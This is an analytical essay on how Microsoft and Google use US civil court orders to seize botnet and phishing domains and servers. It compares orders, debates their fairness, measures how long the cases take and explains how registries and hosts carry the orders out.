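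Internet companies have disputed this use of the All Writs Act. In a copyright case, a group of service providers argued in a brief published by the digital rights organisation EFF (2015) that a neutral provider is not in active concert with its customers. They also argued that plaintiffs can't use the act to get orders against companies outside the lawsuit.

Providers in botnet cases have less reason to fight a court order. They gain nothing by keeping a criminal customer, and an order protects them from complaints that they cut the customer off unfairly. According to Microsoft's lawyers, hosts of malicious infrastructure in the United States have for decades asked for a court order before acting. Because providers cooperate, judges seldom have to decide the limits of the act.

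A plaintiff can avoid the problem by suing the provider. In 2012 Microsoft sued Peng Yong, whose Chinese company ran a domain with 70,000 malicious subdomains. The court let Microsoft take over the domain, and Peng got it back in a settlement after agreeing to find and block malicious subdomains. In the Kelihos case, the Czech company DotFree agreed to check the identities of people who registered subdomains. Three months later Microsoft named a suspected operator and credited DotFree's help. But suing a provider is a serious accusation, and a judge who hears only the plaintiff may rule wrongly.

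### Reading the BadBox 2.0 order

The BadBox order begins by forbidding the operators to send malware, run the botnet, sell access to infected devices or use the listed domains anywhere in the world. Breaking these rules would be contempt of court, but that is unlikely to deter people who already ignore criminal law. The order's practical effect therefore comes from its instructions to other companies.

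The strongest instructions are for registries and rest on the All Writs Act. Within three business days, or as soon as practicable, a registry must move each listed domain to a registrar that Google chooses. If the old registrar doesn't help, the registry has five business days to make the change itself. Google then decides where the domain leads, so it can send traffic from infected devices to a sinkhole. The registry must also prevent the operators from taking the domain back.

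The order is less strict with hosting companies. Google may serve it on them with a request to use "best efforts" to block traffic, disable the servers and cut off the operators' services. Under the order, they should also preserve evidence, give Google the customer's contact and billing records, and say nothing to the customer until they have finished. If a listed domain also carries unrelated content, the host should move that content to a new domain and tell its owner how to contact Google's lawyer. This could save an innocent business from losing its website, but the business would find out only after the move.

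Google has to return to the judge to add domains to the list. For new hosting, the judge asks hosts to block other addresses that Google identifies in a "supplemental request", but the order doesn't specify whether that request needs the judge's approval.

### How the Trickbot order differed

The Trickbot order of October 2020 targeted servers. According to Lubin and Marinotti, it covered data centres and hosting providers in Arizona, California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Pennsylvania, and let Microsoft add new addresses without going back to court. Microsoft said it combined the order with technical action by telecommunications providers around the world, in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (2020).

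| | Trickbot, 2020 | BadBox 2.0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Numerical addresses of command servers | Domains |
| Companies ordered to act | Data centres and hosting providers in six states | Registries |
| What they had to do | Disable the servers and block their traffic | Transfer the domains to Google's control |
| Other companies | Telecommunications providers helped separately | Google could ask hosts for best efforts |
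| Adding new targets | Microsoft asked the same companies directly | Google asked the judge to add domains |

The Trickbot terms work well against an operator who changes servers quickly, because the plaintiff can send a new address faster than a judge can hold a hearing. But they make the plaintiff responsible for choosing the targets, and a court order backs every request. They also work only while the operator uses companies covered by the order.

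In Microsoft's case against ZeroAccess, a Texas court ordered 45 American internet providers to block their customers from connecting to listed addresses. Such an order can protect American victims from a server in a country that won't cooperate, but it doesn't protect victims elsewhere.

### Testing the method

Lubin and Marinotti, both law professors, argue that these orders misuse ordinary legal tools. In reply, Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023) defend the orders in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*. Hogan-Burney managed the Microsoft department that included its cybercrime unit, and Ramsey is a lawyer who specialises in such cases.

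#### Temporary orders with lasting effects

Courts developed restraining orders and preliminary injunctions to keep the situation stable until trial, which is why Lubin and Marinotti object to plaintiffs using them as a final remedy. They also suspect that plaintiffs exaggerate the urgency.

Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that courts have always adapted injunctions to new kinds of harm, and that many lawsuits end without a trial. If defendants know about a case and don't appear, the court can enter a default judgment. Before seeking one, Microsoft spends months trying to identify and contact the defendants, in their own language if it knows it.

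In its *Order* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against a hacking group called Thallium after nobody objected. The Waledac case also ended in a default judgment, which transferred the domains to Microsoft.

The defendants in the Glupteba case did appear, and Google fought them in court until November 2022, when the judge entered a default judgment against them as a punishment. She refused to reconsider in *Google LLC v. Dmitry Starovikov, et al* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022). The defendants had misrepresented their employment, sought information from Google while withholding their own, and tried to extort money in return for shutting down the botnet. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* says the company had expected them to try to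 use the lawsuit to learn about its defences. The court ordered the defendants and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees.

Plaintiffs often see their cases through, and the urgency is usually real. An investigation may take months, but once the operator hears of it, the plaintiff may have only hours to act. The remaining weakness is that a default judgment rests on evidence from one side. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey call the defendants "participants" because they could come to court at any time, but that doesn't mean anyone has challenged the evidence.

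#### Whether judges can check the lists

Lubin and Marinotti doubt that a one-sided hearing is an adequate check, because a judge who understands how a botnet works may still be unable to tell whether a particular address on a long list belongs to it.

Hogan-Burney and Ramsey respond that federal judges decide patent cases about cancer drugs, artificial intelligence and nuclear physics. They say that judges in botnet cases question both witnesses and lawyers, and limit their orders to infrastructure within their jurisdiction. Judges sometimes grant less than the plaintiff wants. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Temporary Restraining Order & Order to Show Cause*, a judge who had heard only from Microsoft granted it a restraining order against a company called Premier Selling Technologies, but not all the relief it had requested.

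The comparison with patent cases is weak because a patent judge normally hears experts from both sides. One-sided hearings have led to serious findings against companies that had no chance to reply. Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014) quotes a judge who found good cause to believe that No-IP's parent company was itself breaking a law against abusive domain registration. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey blame the outage that followed on how Microsoft carried out the order, and say the company has since improved its planning.

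They also describe how Microsoft consults governments, asks outside security specialists to review its list, and contacts the owners of hacked websites before it files. These are sensible precautions, but Microsoft decides how to carry them out, and some of the work never appears in the court record. A judge could ask for a sworn account of these precautions.

A court monitor, also called a special master, offers a more independent check. The court appoints the monitor, who can then approve the seizure of new domains without a fresh hearing. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that a monitor with cybercrime expertise would answer the objection about judges. But in Microsoft's case against Phosphorus, an Iranian hacking group, the court appointed a monitor only with the final judgment, after it had issued four additional injunctions. By then it was too late for the monitor to check the original list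 of domains.

Lubin and Marinotti propose a better remedy for the first hearing. Courts could appoint independent experts, as the US foreign intelligence court can, or let the affected hosting providers take part and speak for their customers. Either would give the judge a second opinion without alerting the operator. The objection therefore still applies to the first list, which usually does the most damage if it is wrong.

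#### The size of the bond

The bonds in Microsoft's botnet cases have ranged from $50,000 to $250,000. Lubin and Marinotti call these sums absurdly low for seizures that could damage other businesses or relations with foreign governments. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that the bond depends on the cost to the party subject to the order, that the infrastructure serves only criminals, and that a defendant who disagrees can ask for a larger bond.

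That is a fair answer if the list is accurate, since a botnet operator has no lawful income to protect. But a bond matters most when there has been a mistake. Even a $250,000 bond would have provided only about five cents for each of the nearly five million innocent subdomains cut off in 2014.

A larger bond might not solve the problem either. It covers parties that the court has wrongly restrained, and a hosting company's customers are not usually parties. They could lose their websites without a clear claim to the money. The order would help them more if it required the plaintiff to compensate outsiders and gave them a quick way to get back online.

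#### Private companies making public policy

When Microsoft chooses a botnet to attack, it also decides which victims get help and which foreign networks may be affected. Lubin and Marinotti think elected governments should set these priorities, and that the stream of private lawsuits makes it easier for governments to avoid doing so. They also want to know how companies and the authorities divide the work. For example, US Cyber Command, part of the American military, was running its own operation against the Trickbot botnet at around the same time as Microsoft's.

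Hogan-Burney and Ramsey see nothing unusual in a victim suing the people who harm it. They say that better international institutions would be welcome but may take years to build, and that companies can't leave their customers unprotected until then. They add that Microsoft coordinates some operations with governments but does not take direction from them.

Their argument for acting now is persuasive if the seizures work. They acknowledge that some botnets keep part of their infrastructure but say that Microsoft and its customers still get "actual sustained relief". They give no figures. Lubin and Marinotti propose routine reports on the results of each operation, so that a judge considering the next application could see how earlier orders had turned out.

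## How long the orders take, first and repeat

A US judge can issue an emergency order within a day of the complaint, but a takedown often takes months to prepare. A takedown has five stages: investigating the target, drafting the court papers, waiting for the court's decision, waiting until everyone involved can act at the same time, and waiting for registries and hosting providers to act. Court records give reliable dates for little besides the decision.

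### Amadey and StealC, day by day

The case against Amadey and StealC has the fullest public timetable, because Microsoft has published a dated list of the court papers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Microsoft files the complaint and emergency motions | 0 |
| 11 June | The court issues the restraining order | 1 |
| 15–19 June | Police in several countries act | 5–9 |
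| 23 June | Microsoft asks the court to unseal the case and modify the order | 13 |
| 24 June | Microsoft and the police announce the operation | 14 |
| 25 June | The court issues a modified restraining order | 15 |
| 7 July | The court issues a preliminary injunction | 27 |

The judge took one day to deal with a large application from Microsoft, issuing six separate orders on 11 June. Microsoft had asked to exceed the page limit, and three of its lawyers needed permission to appear in that court. It also supplied drafts of at least four of the orders it wanted.

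Four days, including a weekend, then passed before the police acted. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, had already brought the authorities together to plan an action week. From 15 to 19 June they disabled 326 servers and 142 domains used by Amadey, StealC and SocGholish, which spreads through fake browser updates (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026).

Microsoft probably chose its filing date to fit the police timetable. The restraining order lasts 14 days, and a company that files too early uses up some of them waiting for its partners. But if it files too late, it may not have an order when the police start seizing servers, which alerts the operator.

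The case stayed sealed for five days after the action week. On 23 June, Microsoft asked the court to unseal it, and the next day it published a formal notice to the defendants. The delay may have given registries and registrars time to transfer or disable the domains and preserve what was on them, as the order required.

The court issued the modified restraining order on 25 June, two days after Microsoft asked for it and 14 days after the original. The original would normally have expired that day, so the new order probably extended it as well as changing it. The preliminary injunction came 12 days later, within a second 14-day period. The defendants had 21 days from the notice, until 15 July, to answer the complaint, but the court didn't have to wait for their answer before granting the injunction.

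### Other cases

Few other cases have such a complete set of dates. In the table below, dates in italics come from announcements or news reports, and the others come from court papers or docket entries. A dash marks a missing date. Brackets in the first-order column show the number of days since the complaint, and brackets in the next two columns show the number of days since the first order.

| Case | Complaint | First order | Case made public | Preliminary injunction |
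|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amadey and StealC | 10 June 2026 | 11 June (1 day) | 24 June (13 days) | 7 July (26 days) |
| Fox Tempest, fraudulent code-signing certificates | – | *May 2026* | *May 2026* | 22 May 2026 (at most 21 days) |
| Tycoon 2FA, phishing service | – | – | *4 March 2026* | – |
| RaccoonO365, phishing service | – | – | *16 September 2025* | – |
| BadBox 2.0, botnet | – | 30 May 2025 | – | 27 June (28 days) |
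| Lumma, password-stealing malware | *13 May 2025* | *13–17 May (0–4 days)* | *21 May (4–8 days)* | – |
| Storm-2139, misuse of AI services | 19 December 2024 | – | *10 January 2025* | – |
| Fake ONNX, phishing kits | – | – | *21 November 2024* | – |
| Star Blizzard, Russian state hackers | – | – | *3 October 2024* | – |
| Storm-1152, fraudulent email accounts | – | *7 December 2023* | *13 December (6 days)* | – |
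| CryptBot, password-stealing malware | – | 21 April 2023 | – | Hearing set for 4 May (13 days) |
| Lookalike domains used in email fraud | 13 July 2021 | *Probably 16 July (3 days)* | *By 19 July (3 days)* | – |
| Trickbot, botnet | – | *October 2020* | – | – |
| Covid-19 phishing | *30 June 2020* | 1 July (1 day) | *By 7 July (up to 6 days)* | – |
| Necurs, botnet | – | – | – | 31 March 2020 |
| Thallium, North Korean state hackers | 18 December 2019 | – | – | – |

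Some well-known cases are missing dates. For RaccoonO365, Microsoft (2025) announced the seizure of 338 websites under a New York court order without giving the date of the complaint. Crowell & Moring (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft against Fake ONNX, gives the date of the unsealing but not of the filing. The dates that companies publish also need checking. Microsoft's catalogue of cases lists Storm-1152 under September 2023, but the company elsewhere dates the court order to 7 December. The catalogue also lists Tycoon 2FA under February 2026, but the announcement came in March.

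#### The court's decision

Judges appear to decide on the first order within about four days of the complaint, based on the four cases with dates for both. In the Covid-19 phishing case, Microsoft filed its complaint on 30 June 2020, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued its order the next day.

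The case over lookalike domains took slightly longer. Microsoft filed its complaint on a Tuesday (Microsoft, 2021). JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) reports that the judge granted the order on a Friday and that Microsoft confirmed on the following Monday that it had received it. In the Lumma case, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Microsoft sued on Tuesday 13 May 2025 and received a sealed order that week.

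Four cases are a small sample, and Microsoft won them all. Its lawyers had years of practice and knew what judges wanted to see, so a first-time plaintiff might wait longer. If a judge turned down an application and the file stayed sealed, the public would not hear about it.

A ready-made draft also speeds up an order. The judge filled in the hearing date on the draft of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* against the CryptBot operators and signed it at 4:15 on a Friday afternoon.

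#### From the order to the announcement

The time between a court order and the coordinated takedown varies more than the time the court takes to decide. In every case where both dates are known, the announcement came less than two weeks after the order. The Amadey and StealC case took longest, at 13 days. For Storm-1152, the wait was six days. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Wins Takedown Court Order for Phony Account Seller* (2023) reports that the court unsealed that order on 13 December. The target was a handful of websites.

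A large operation can also move quickly. The Lumma operation involved about 2,300 domains, the Justice Department, and police agencies in Europe and Japan, but the case became public eight days after the complaint. The time from complaint to announcement is only an upper limit on the wait for an order, because the seizures usually come before the announcement.

A case can stay sealed for longer. Microsoft filed the Storm-2139 case on 19 December 2024 (Law360, 2024), and the papers became public 22 days later. The court had authorised Microsoft to seize a website, but the investigation continued after the seizure. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) reports that Microsoft named some of the developers in an amended complaint on 27 February, ten weeks after the original complaint.

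#### Injunctions and final judgments

Preliminary injunctions usually follow within two to four weeks because restraining orders have a 14-day limit. In the CryptBot case, the judge gave the defendants a week to oppose the injunction and set the hearing for the day before the restraining order expired. In the BadBox 2.0 case, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York extended the restraining order after a week and granted the injunction on the last day of the extension.

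Final judgments take much longer. Microsoft sued Thallium in December 2019, a magistrate judge recommended judgment 11 months later, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia adopted the recommendation in an order stamped 5 April 2021. In the Necurs case, Justia dates the judgment 20 September 2021, almost 18 months after the preliminary injunction. These delays matter little to victims, because the preliminary injunction remains in force, but defendants who never appear can lose their domains for more than a year on a preliminary finding.

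### Months of investigation

Investigations are much harder to date than lawsuits. Companies often say when a criminal service started, but not when they began to investigate it.

The Covid-19 phishing case has one of the clearer timelines. Microsoft's investigators first identified the campaign in December 2019 and blocked it by technical means. The same people returned with emails about the pandemic, and Microsoft sued at the end of June 2020, six or seven months after discovering the campaign. The court took one day to decide.

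Investigators can observe state hackers for longer. Microsoft's *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* describes attacks by Star Blizzard that the company observed between January 2023 and August 2024. The court unsealed an order covering 66 of the group's domains that October. By then the hackers already knew that investigators were tracking them. The Citizen Lab's *Disrupting COLDRIVER* (2024) recounts that the lab and the digital rights organisation Access Now had published a report on Star Blizzard's phishing in August.

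Criminal services often run for a year or more before anyone seizes their domains:

- RaccoonO365 had been stealing passwords since July 2024, about 14 months before the seizure.
- Fox Tempest had operated since May 2025, according to Apostol, in *Microsoft Disrupts Fox Tempest Malware-Signing-as-a-Service Operation Linked to Qilin, Akira, More*. As Internet Cases notes, Microsoft revoked many of its certificates in October 2025, but obtained the restraining order only the following May.
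- Tycoon 2FA appeared in August 2023, and the seizure came 31 months later.

The Tycoon 2FA case is an example of what investigators do in that time. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* says the company tried to buy access to the service, but the operator turned its investigators away and would deal only with people a trusted intermediary had introduced. The security firm Resecurity helped to get access. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced payments, and Health-ISAC, which shares information about threats to hospitals, measured the harm to its members.

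Lawyers then have to put this evidence into court papers. The docket doesn't show how long drafting takes, but it can't take long, because lists of domains become outdated. CyberScoop's *Global coalition dismantles Tycoon 2FA phishing kit* (2026) reports that Tycoon 2FA's operators created large numbers of subdomains, used them briefly and moved on. The main domains and control panels are safer targets for lawyers because they change less often.

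Investigators also keep working while the court considers the case. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports 394,000 infected computers from 16 March to 16 May, which was three days after the complaint.

#### What AI tools saved

In the Amadey and StealC case, Microsoft's investigators used AI tools, including the company's own Copilot, to analyse the malware. They asked questions in plain English instead of working through the code by hand. Microsoft reports that work that would have taken hours or days took minutes.

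A few days are a small part of an investigation that lasts months. AI may have helped more by revealing that the two kinds of malware shared infrastructure, which let Microsoft bring one lawsuit instead of two. But Microsoft also credits the data it pooled with Europol and other partners for revealing the connection, so it is unclear how much the AI tools contributed. Microsoft also sells Copilot, which gives it a reason to emphasise AI's role.

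Faster code analysis also doesn't remove the other causes of delay. Investigators still have to persuade a suspicious criminal to sell to them, and police in eight countries still have to find a week when they can act together.

### How long providers have

The operator may keep a domain for several days after the registry receives the order. The BadBox 2.0 injunction gave registries three business days to move a domain, or five if the old registrar didn't help. If a registry had received the injunction on Friday 27 June 2025, the day the judge signed it, the three-day deadline would have been Wednesday 2 July. The five-day deadline would have been Monday 7 July, because of the Independence Day holiday.

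These are deadlines, and willing companies can act sooner. Microsoft says its partners in the Lumma case, including Cloudflare and the Japanese company GMO Registry, took infrastructure down quickly, but it gives no times. The BadBox order set no deadline for hosting companies.

Foreign companies may have no deadline. In Microsoft's case against Strontium, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, the judge ordered US registries to transfer the domains. SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft* reports that he could only "respectfully request" help from registries abroad.

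### When the operator moves

A first order covers the infrastructure that investigators have found. If the operator sets up a new domain, the plaintiff can go back to the judge, go to the court monitor if the court has appointed one, or contact the provider directly.

#### Supplementary injunctions

Storm-1152, the Vietnamese group that sold fraudulent Outlook accounts, reopened its shop on a new domain after the first injunction, so Microsoft went back to court. Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), announced a supplementary injunction on 31 July 2024, nearly eight months after the first order. Much of that time may have passed before the sellers moved or before Microsoft noticed, so the gap doesn't measure how quickly the court acted.

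The judge signed the final judgment a month later, on 29 August. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* covers five domains and requires the registries, two hosting providers and Cloudflare to keep the group off those domains and servers. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the group from getting round the order, for example by renting a new address from them. This places some of the burden of repeat action on providers, but only those the order names.

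The Amadey and StealC case is a better measure of the court's speed, since the judge modified the restraining order two days after Microsoft asked. If a judge took the same two days to add a new domain, a request on Tuesday would produce an order on Thursday. The registry would then have until the following Tuesday to transfer the domain, assuming the three-business-day deadline from the BadBox case. The process would take up to a week, plus the time needed to find the domain and write the request.

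A week is too long for a botnet like Bugat, whose operators could update nearly all of it within a day. A supplementary injunction works better against a shop like Storm-1152's, which needs customers to find it and loses business whenever it moves.

The wording of the first order can save time too. The CryptBot order appears to let Google add sites to one of its lists without asking the judge again. Two years later, the BadBox order required the court's permission for additions. Google could act faster under the CryptBot order, but nobody would check its additions in advance.

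#### Court monitors

Microsoft has mostly used court monitors, who approve new seizures in the judge's place, against hacking groups that it links to governments. These groups keep registering new domains for phishing and spying.

Some monitors have served for years. Microsoft began its action against Strontium in August 2016, and the monitor served until March 2025. In the case against Nickel, a Chinese group, Microsoft obtained its first order in December 2021, and the monitor served until June 2025. Monitoring was much shorter in the case against Barium, another Chinese group. That case began in October 2017, and the monitoring ended in November 2018. Microsoft says its monitors for the Iranian group Phosphorus and for Thallium are still serving.

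Microsoft says these arrangements let it act "rapidly" or "swiftly", but it doesn't publish how long its monitors take to decide. A monitor would have to decide in less than two days to be faster than the judge in the Amadey and StealC case. A monitor who already knows the hackers' methods could probably do that, but the plaintiff may save more time on drafting, because it should be able to show that a new domain matches an established pattern without explaining the whole operation again.

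A court could require the monitor to report the dates of each request and decision, which would show how long decisions take. It could also require the number of requests refused, because a monitor who approves everything within an hour may not be checking very much.

A plaintiff may also have to wait for a monitor, as Microsoft did in the Phosphorus case. In May 2025 the company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it hoped to get one for Lumma eventually, because it expected the operators to rebuild.

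#### Automated notices

Microsoft's Statutory Automated Disruption programme is meant to speed up the removal of malicious domains and servers. The company uses it against Lumma and pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals use to break into networks. It is updating the programme with what it learned from the Amadey and StealC case.

Microsoft's descriptions leave out most of how the program works. Its name suggests that software finds a target and sends the provider a notice based on an existing law, such as copyright, without a new court order. If so, the notice could go out within minutes of finding the target, and most of the remaining delay would come from the provider.

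A notice is also easier to ignore than an order, especially for a provider in another country. A judge reviews a supplementary injunction and a monitor reviews a new seizure, but the provider may be the only outsider who looks at the evidence behind an automated notice. A provider with thousands of notices has little time to look closely.

The programme therefore makes most sense for clear cases, such as a server running a known pirated copy of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft also uses a court monitor against Cobalt Strike, so it doesn't have to rely on notices alone.

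### The CSIS proposals

Sezaneh Seymour argues in *Civil Takedowns* that the present system is too slow, unpredictable and expensive to use widely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the article as the Trump administration was preparing a new cyber strategy. Seymour points out that plaintiffs pay for investigations and lawyers while the whole public benefits, so most companies have little reason to sue. The cases in the table above fit this argument, since Microsoft or Google brought all of them.

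Model affidavits are the most useful of the proposals. These would be standard sworn statements setting out the technical evidence plaintiffs should provide, including how the infrastructure connects to the crime, what risks a seizure carries and how they will preserve evidence. Microsoft can adapt its old filings, but a bank or hospital suing for the first time has to work out what a judge expects. A template would cut drafting time and make mistakes easier to spot. Creating one wouldn't require an act of Congress, and CSIS suggests the Justice Department could develop pilot programmes while larger reforms wait.

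CSIS also wants courts to accept weaker evidence for a temporary, reversible takedown than for a permanent one. This resembles the present system, in which a restraining order comes first and a final judgment much later. Lowering the standard for temporary takedowns would save little time if judges already decide within days, and it would increase the risk to innocent businesses. The owner of a wrongly suspended site doesn't get back the lost sales, even if the site later comes back online.

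A lower standard of proof would be easier to defend for repeat orders. If a court has already found that a group runs a botnet, and a new domain answers infected machines the way the old ones did, the plaintiff shouldn't have to prove the whole case again. The court could allow a short suspension on that evidence and require more evidence to transfer the domain.

In the most ambitious proposal, CSIS suggests that Congress could create a special court for takedowns, with its own procedures, modelled partly on the US foreign intelligence court. As a smaller step, existing courts could use specialised magistrates, standard orders and fixed timetables.

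Speed alone is a weak reason to create a special court. Judges took between one and about four days in the cases that can be measured, so an instant decision would have saved at most about four days. Faster decisions wouldn't shorten investigations, bring police forces together sooner or give a US order more force abroad. Congress has also failed five times to pass a narrower change that would let prosecutors seek injunctions against more botnets, so a new court could take years to create.

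Expertise is a better reason to create a specialist court. Its judges could question a list of addresses more closely than a judge who sees one such case in a career, which would partly answer Lubin and Marinotti's objection. But existing courts could appoint independent experts, as Lubin and Marinotti propose, and standard orders would help first-time plaintiffs without a new court.

CSIS accepts that takedowns are generally temporary and that attackers can rebuild fairly quickly, but argues that even a short disruption makes them lose money and victims. It proposes no subsidy for plaintiffs, who would still have to pay for the investigation. Easier paperwork may therefore lead to lawsuits from more companies that have already investigated, such as security firms and large banks, but small businesses are still unlikely to sue.

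## Carrying out an order on domains and servers

Once a judge has signed the order, the plaintiff's lawyers send it to the registries, registrars and hosting providers, whose technicians carry it out. A registry only has to edit a database, but a hosting provider has to disconnect a particular machine without damaging the evidence on it. Sometimes officers collect the machine.

### Redirecting a domain

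A registry lists the name servers for every domain name under its ending. These machines supply the name's current numerical address. Seizing a domain mostly means replacing the operator's name servers with the plaintiff's, as Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft Grabs No-IP.com Domains* explains. The registry also locks the record so that the operator can't change it back. ICANN's *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats* describes the lock as three status codes, which block transfers, deletion and updates. A lock alone wouldn't stop a botnet, because the site and its email would keep working, as *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021) points out.

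After the change, an infected computer looks up its usual domain and gets the address of a sinkhole. It connects and checks in as before. The sinkhole records the time and the computer's address but sends no commands. The operator's server may still be running, but the malware can no longer find it by name.

The switch isn't instant, because machines across the internet keep copies of recent lookups. *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), by No-IP, a company that manages domain names, says a change took up to 24 hours to spread worldwide. Until then, some infected computers can still reach the operator.

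The plaintiff passes the logged addresses to internet providers and to national response teams, which handle computer security incidents. A provider can match an address and a time to a customer and warn that person. In 2012 Microsoft filtered the traffic of 3322.org, the Chinese-run domain with 70,000 malicious subdomains. Microsoft says that in 16 days it blocked 609 million connections from 7.6 million addresses, and that it shared what it learned with response teams in more than 40 countries. The number of infected computers could be higher or lower than 7.6 million, since several computers can share one address and one computer can use several.

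Some domains don't need a sinkhole. In the Lumma case, Microsoft redirected about 1,300 of some 2,300 domains. If a page only sells malware or imitates a login screen, disabling the domain name is enough. JURIST reports that in the 2021 case over lookalike domains, the court ordered registrars to put the names on "client hold" and prevent any change or transfer until the registrations expired. A registrar can lift a client hold itself, so a plaintiff who doubts the registrar should ask the registry for the equivalent, a server hold. ICANN notes that a server hold is easy to reverse in case of a mistake.

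### Disconnecting a server

Because Rustock relied on numerical addresses, Microsoft needed the physical servers seized. In March 2011, US marshals removed the command servers from several American data centres under a sealed order, which the court unsealed only after the raids, according to iTnews. Rustock had been sending more than 30 billion spam emails a day. The raids took it offline, and Microsoft later referred the case for criminal investigation.

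Taking the hardware preserves the evidence on it, such as customer lists and logs. But it requires officers at every site, so it makes most sense when a botnet depends on a limited number of servers in one country.

More often, the hosting provider carries out the order. Under the Trickbot order, providers also had to keep the operators from reaching content on the disabled servers and from renting new ones, according to Lubin and Marinotti. The provider should disconnect the server from the network and leave the disk alone, because wiping it for the next customer, as providers normally do when an account is cancelled, would destroy the evidence. The 2026 order against Amadey and StealC therefore requires companies to isolate and preserve the content, according to Microsoft.

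According to Lubin and Marinotti, the hackers had hijacked some of the Trickbot servers, so disabling one could also shut down the business that was paying for it. A provider can reduce the harm by contacting that customer as soon as secrecy allows.

### Blocking names that don't exist yet

When malware uses a domain generation algorithm, a registry can either block a future name or create it and give it to defenders. Blocking the name keeps the operator out but collects no information, whereas defenders who control the name can point it to a sinkhole, which reveals the victims.

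Creating names takes more paperwork. ICANN says that a registry should first get a waiver from parts of its contract, and that the timing depends on ICANN. But defenders could run a sinkhole by registering only a few names for each period and blocking the rest, because an infected computer works through its list of names until one answers.

Microsoft combined the methods in 2022 against ZLoader, malware that stole passwords and installed ransomware. It seized 65 domains already in use and 319 that the malware's algorithm had generated, redirected them to sinkholes, and had future registrations blocked.

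The Necurs botnet was a much larger job, with more than six million predicted domains to block across 35 countries. The American court order covered only infrastructure in the United States, so Microsoft needed cooperation elsewhere. If even one registry had declined to block its share of the domains, the operators could have used them to regain control of the botnet.

### Why everything has to happen at once

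An operator who still has one working command server can keep control of the botnet by using it to send infected computers the addresses of new servers before the other seizures happen. If the registry acts on Monday and the hosting provider on Wednesday, the operator also has two days to copy the server's data and erase the disk. Plaintiffs therefore try to agree with every company on a time for the seizures while the case is still under seal.

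Investigators have to keep watching for new activity after they carry out an order. When Microsoft and European police acted against the ZeroAccess botnet in December 2013, its operators tried to rebuild it on new addresses. According to Microsoft, investigators quickly traced those addresses, and the operators eventually abandoned the botnet.

#### RaccoonO365

RaccoonO365 rented out fake Microsoft login pages, and its customers had stolen at least 5,000 passwords in 94 countries. Much of the service was behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic between visitors and websites, so anyone who looked up a phishing page saw Cloudflare's address instead of the real server's. Cloudflare had also registered many of the domains, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft DCU's Takedown of RaccoonO365* (2025).

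ITPro's *Microsoft and Cloudflare just took down a major phishing operation* reports that Cloudflare had already been removing RaccoonO365 domains one at a time in response to complaints, which gave the operators time to replace each one. Cloudflare (2025) describes the September operation as a deliberate change from single removals to one large takedown. The company compared how the criminals had signed up for its services and used the pattern to find their other domains and dozens of accounts running scripts on its network.

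Between 2 and 4 September 2025, Cloudflare banned the domains, put phishing warnings in front of them, stopped the scripts and suspended the accounts, according to its statement in MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Participates in Global Operation to Disrupt RaccoonO365*. On 16 September, Microsoft announced the seizure of 338 domains.

Three days is slow for taking down a botnet, but a phishing service has no infected computers to move. Its operators can still keep their customers. Security Boulevard found that one of the group's cryptocurrency addresses kept receiving payments until 13 September, nine days after Cloudflare had finished. On 22 September the seller was offering to send 50,000 phishing messages for $1,000, with 300 stolen logins guaranteed. The seizure took the websites, but the seller still had his contacts and the accounts he had already broken into. Police in Nigeria made arrests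 linked to the service in December.

Cloudflare (2026) says it used the same method again in March 2026, removing the scripts behind Tycoon 2FA at the same time as Microsoft's civil action.

#### YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man

The October 2026 action shows why it can help to act against several services at once. In 2025, Japanese police alerted Microsoft to phishing messages that imitated well-known brands. The investigation first led to CoGUI, which sold ready-made phishing sites. By mid-2026, CoGUI's customers were moving to another service, Iron Man, so seizing CoGUI alone would have achieved little. YAM Store sold both groups what they needed to send their messages, such as hacked or fraudulent Microsoft and Google accounts.

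Greig reports that Microsoft used a US court order to seize and redirect domains belonging to the three services. Microsoft also disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to YAM Store and began removing infrastructure from its own cloud. It was both the plaintiff and one of the hosting providers, and it presumably didn't need a judge's permission to close accounts that broke its own rules.

Microsoft was also blocking more than 100,000 domains that the criminals used for impersonation. This blocking probably works through Microsoft's own browser and email filters, which would make it weaker than seizure because people using other companies' products could still open the pages.

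### Registries and providers abroad

A foreign registry or hosting provider may treat a US order as just a well-documented complaint. In one case, Microsoft listed Verisign alongside a German registrar that had sold the defendants domain names under .ca, Canada's country-code domain. The US judge could only ask the foreign companies for help, as in the Strontium case.

ICANN's framework encourages registries to reply to reports within 24 hours, even if only to say that they will do nothing. But the framework is voluntary and written for generic top-level domains. It suggests that registries give priority to police in their own country, so a plaintiff should ask the police or response team there to make the request.

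If a foreign provider ignores the order, the plaintiff may be able to bypass the provider. For example, the American registry for .org controlled 3322.org, so Microsoft could take over the domain without the Chinese company's consent. A server is much less useful to a botnet once no domains lead to it.

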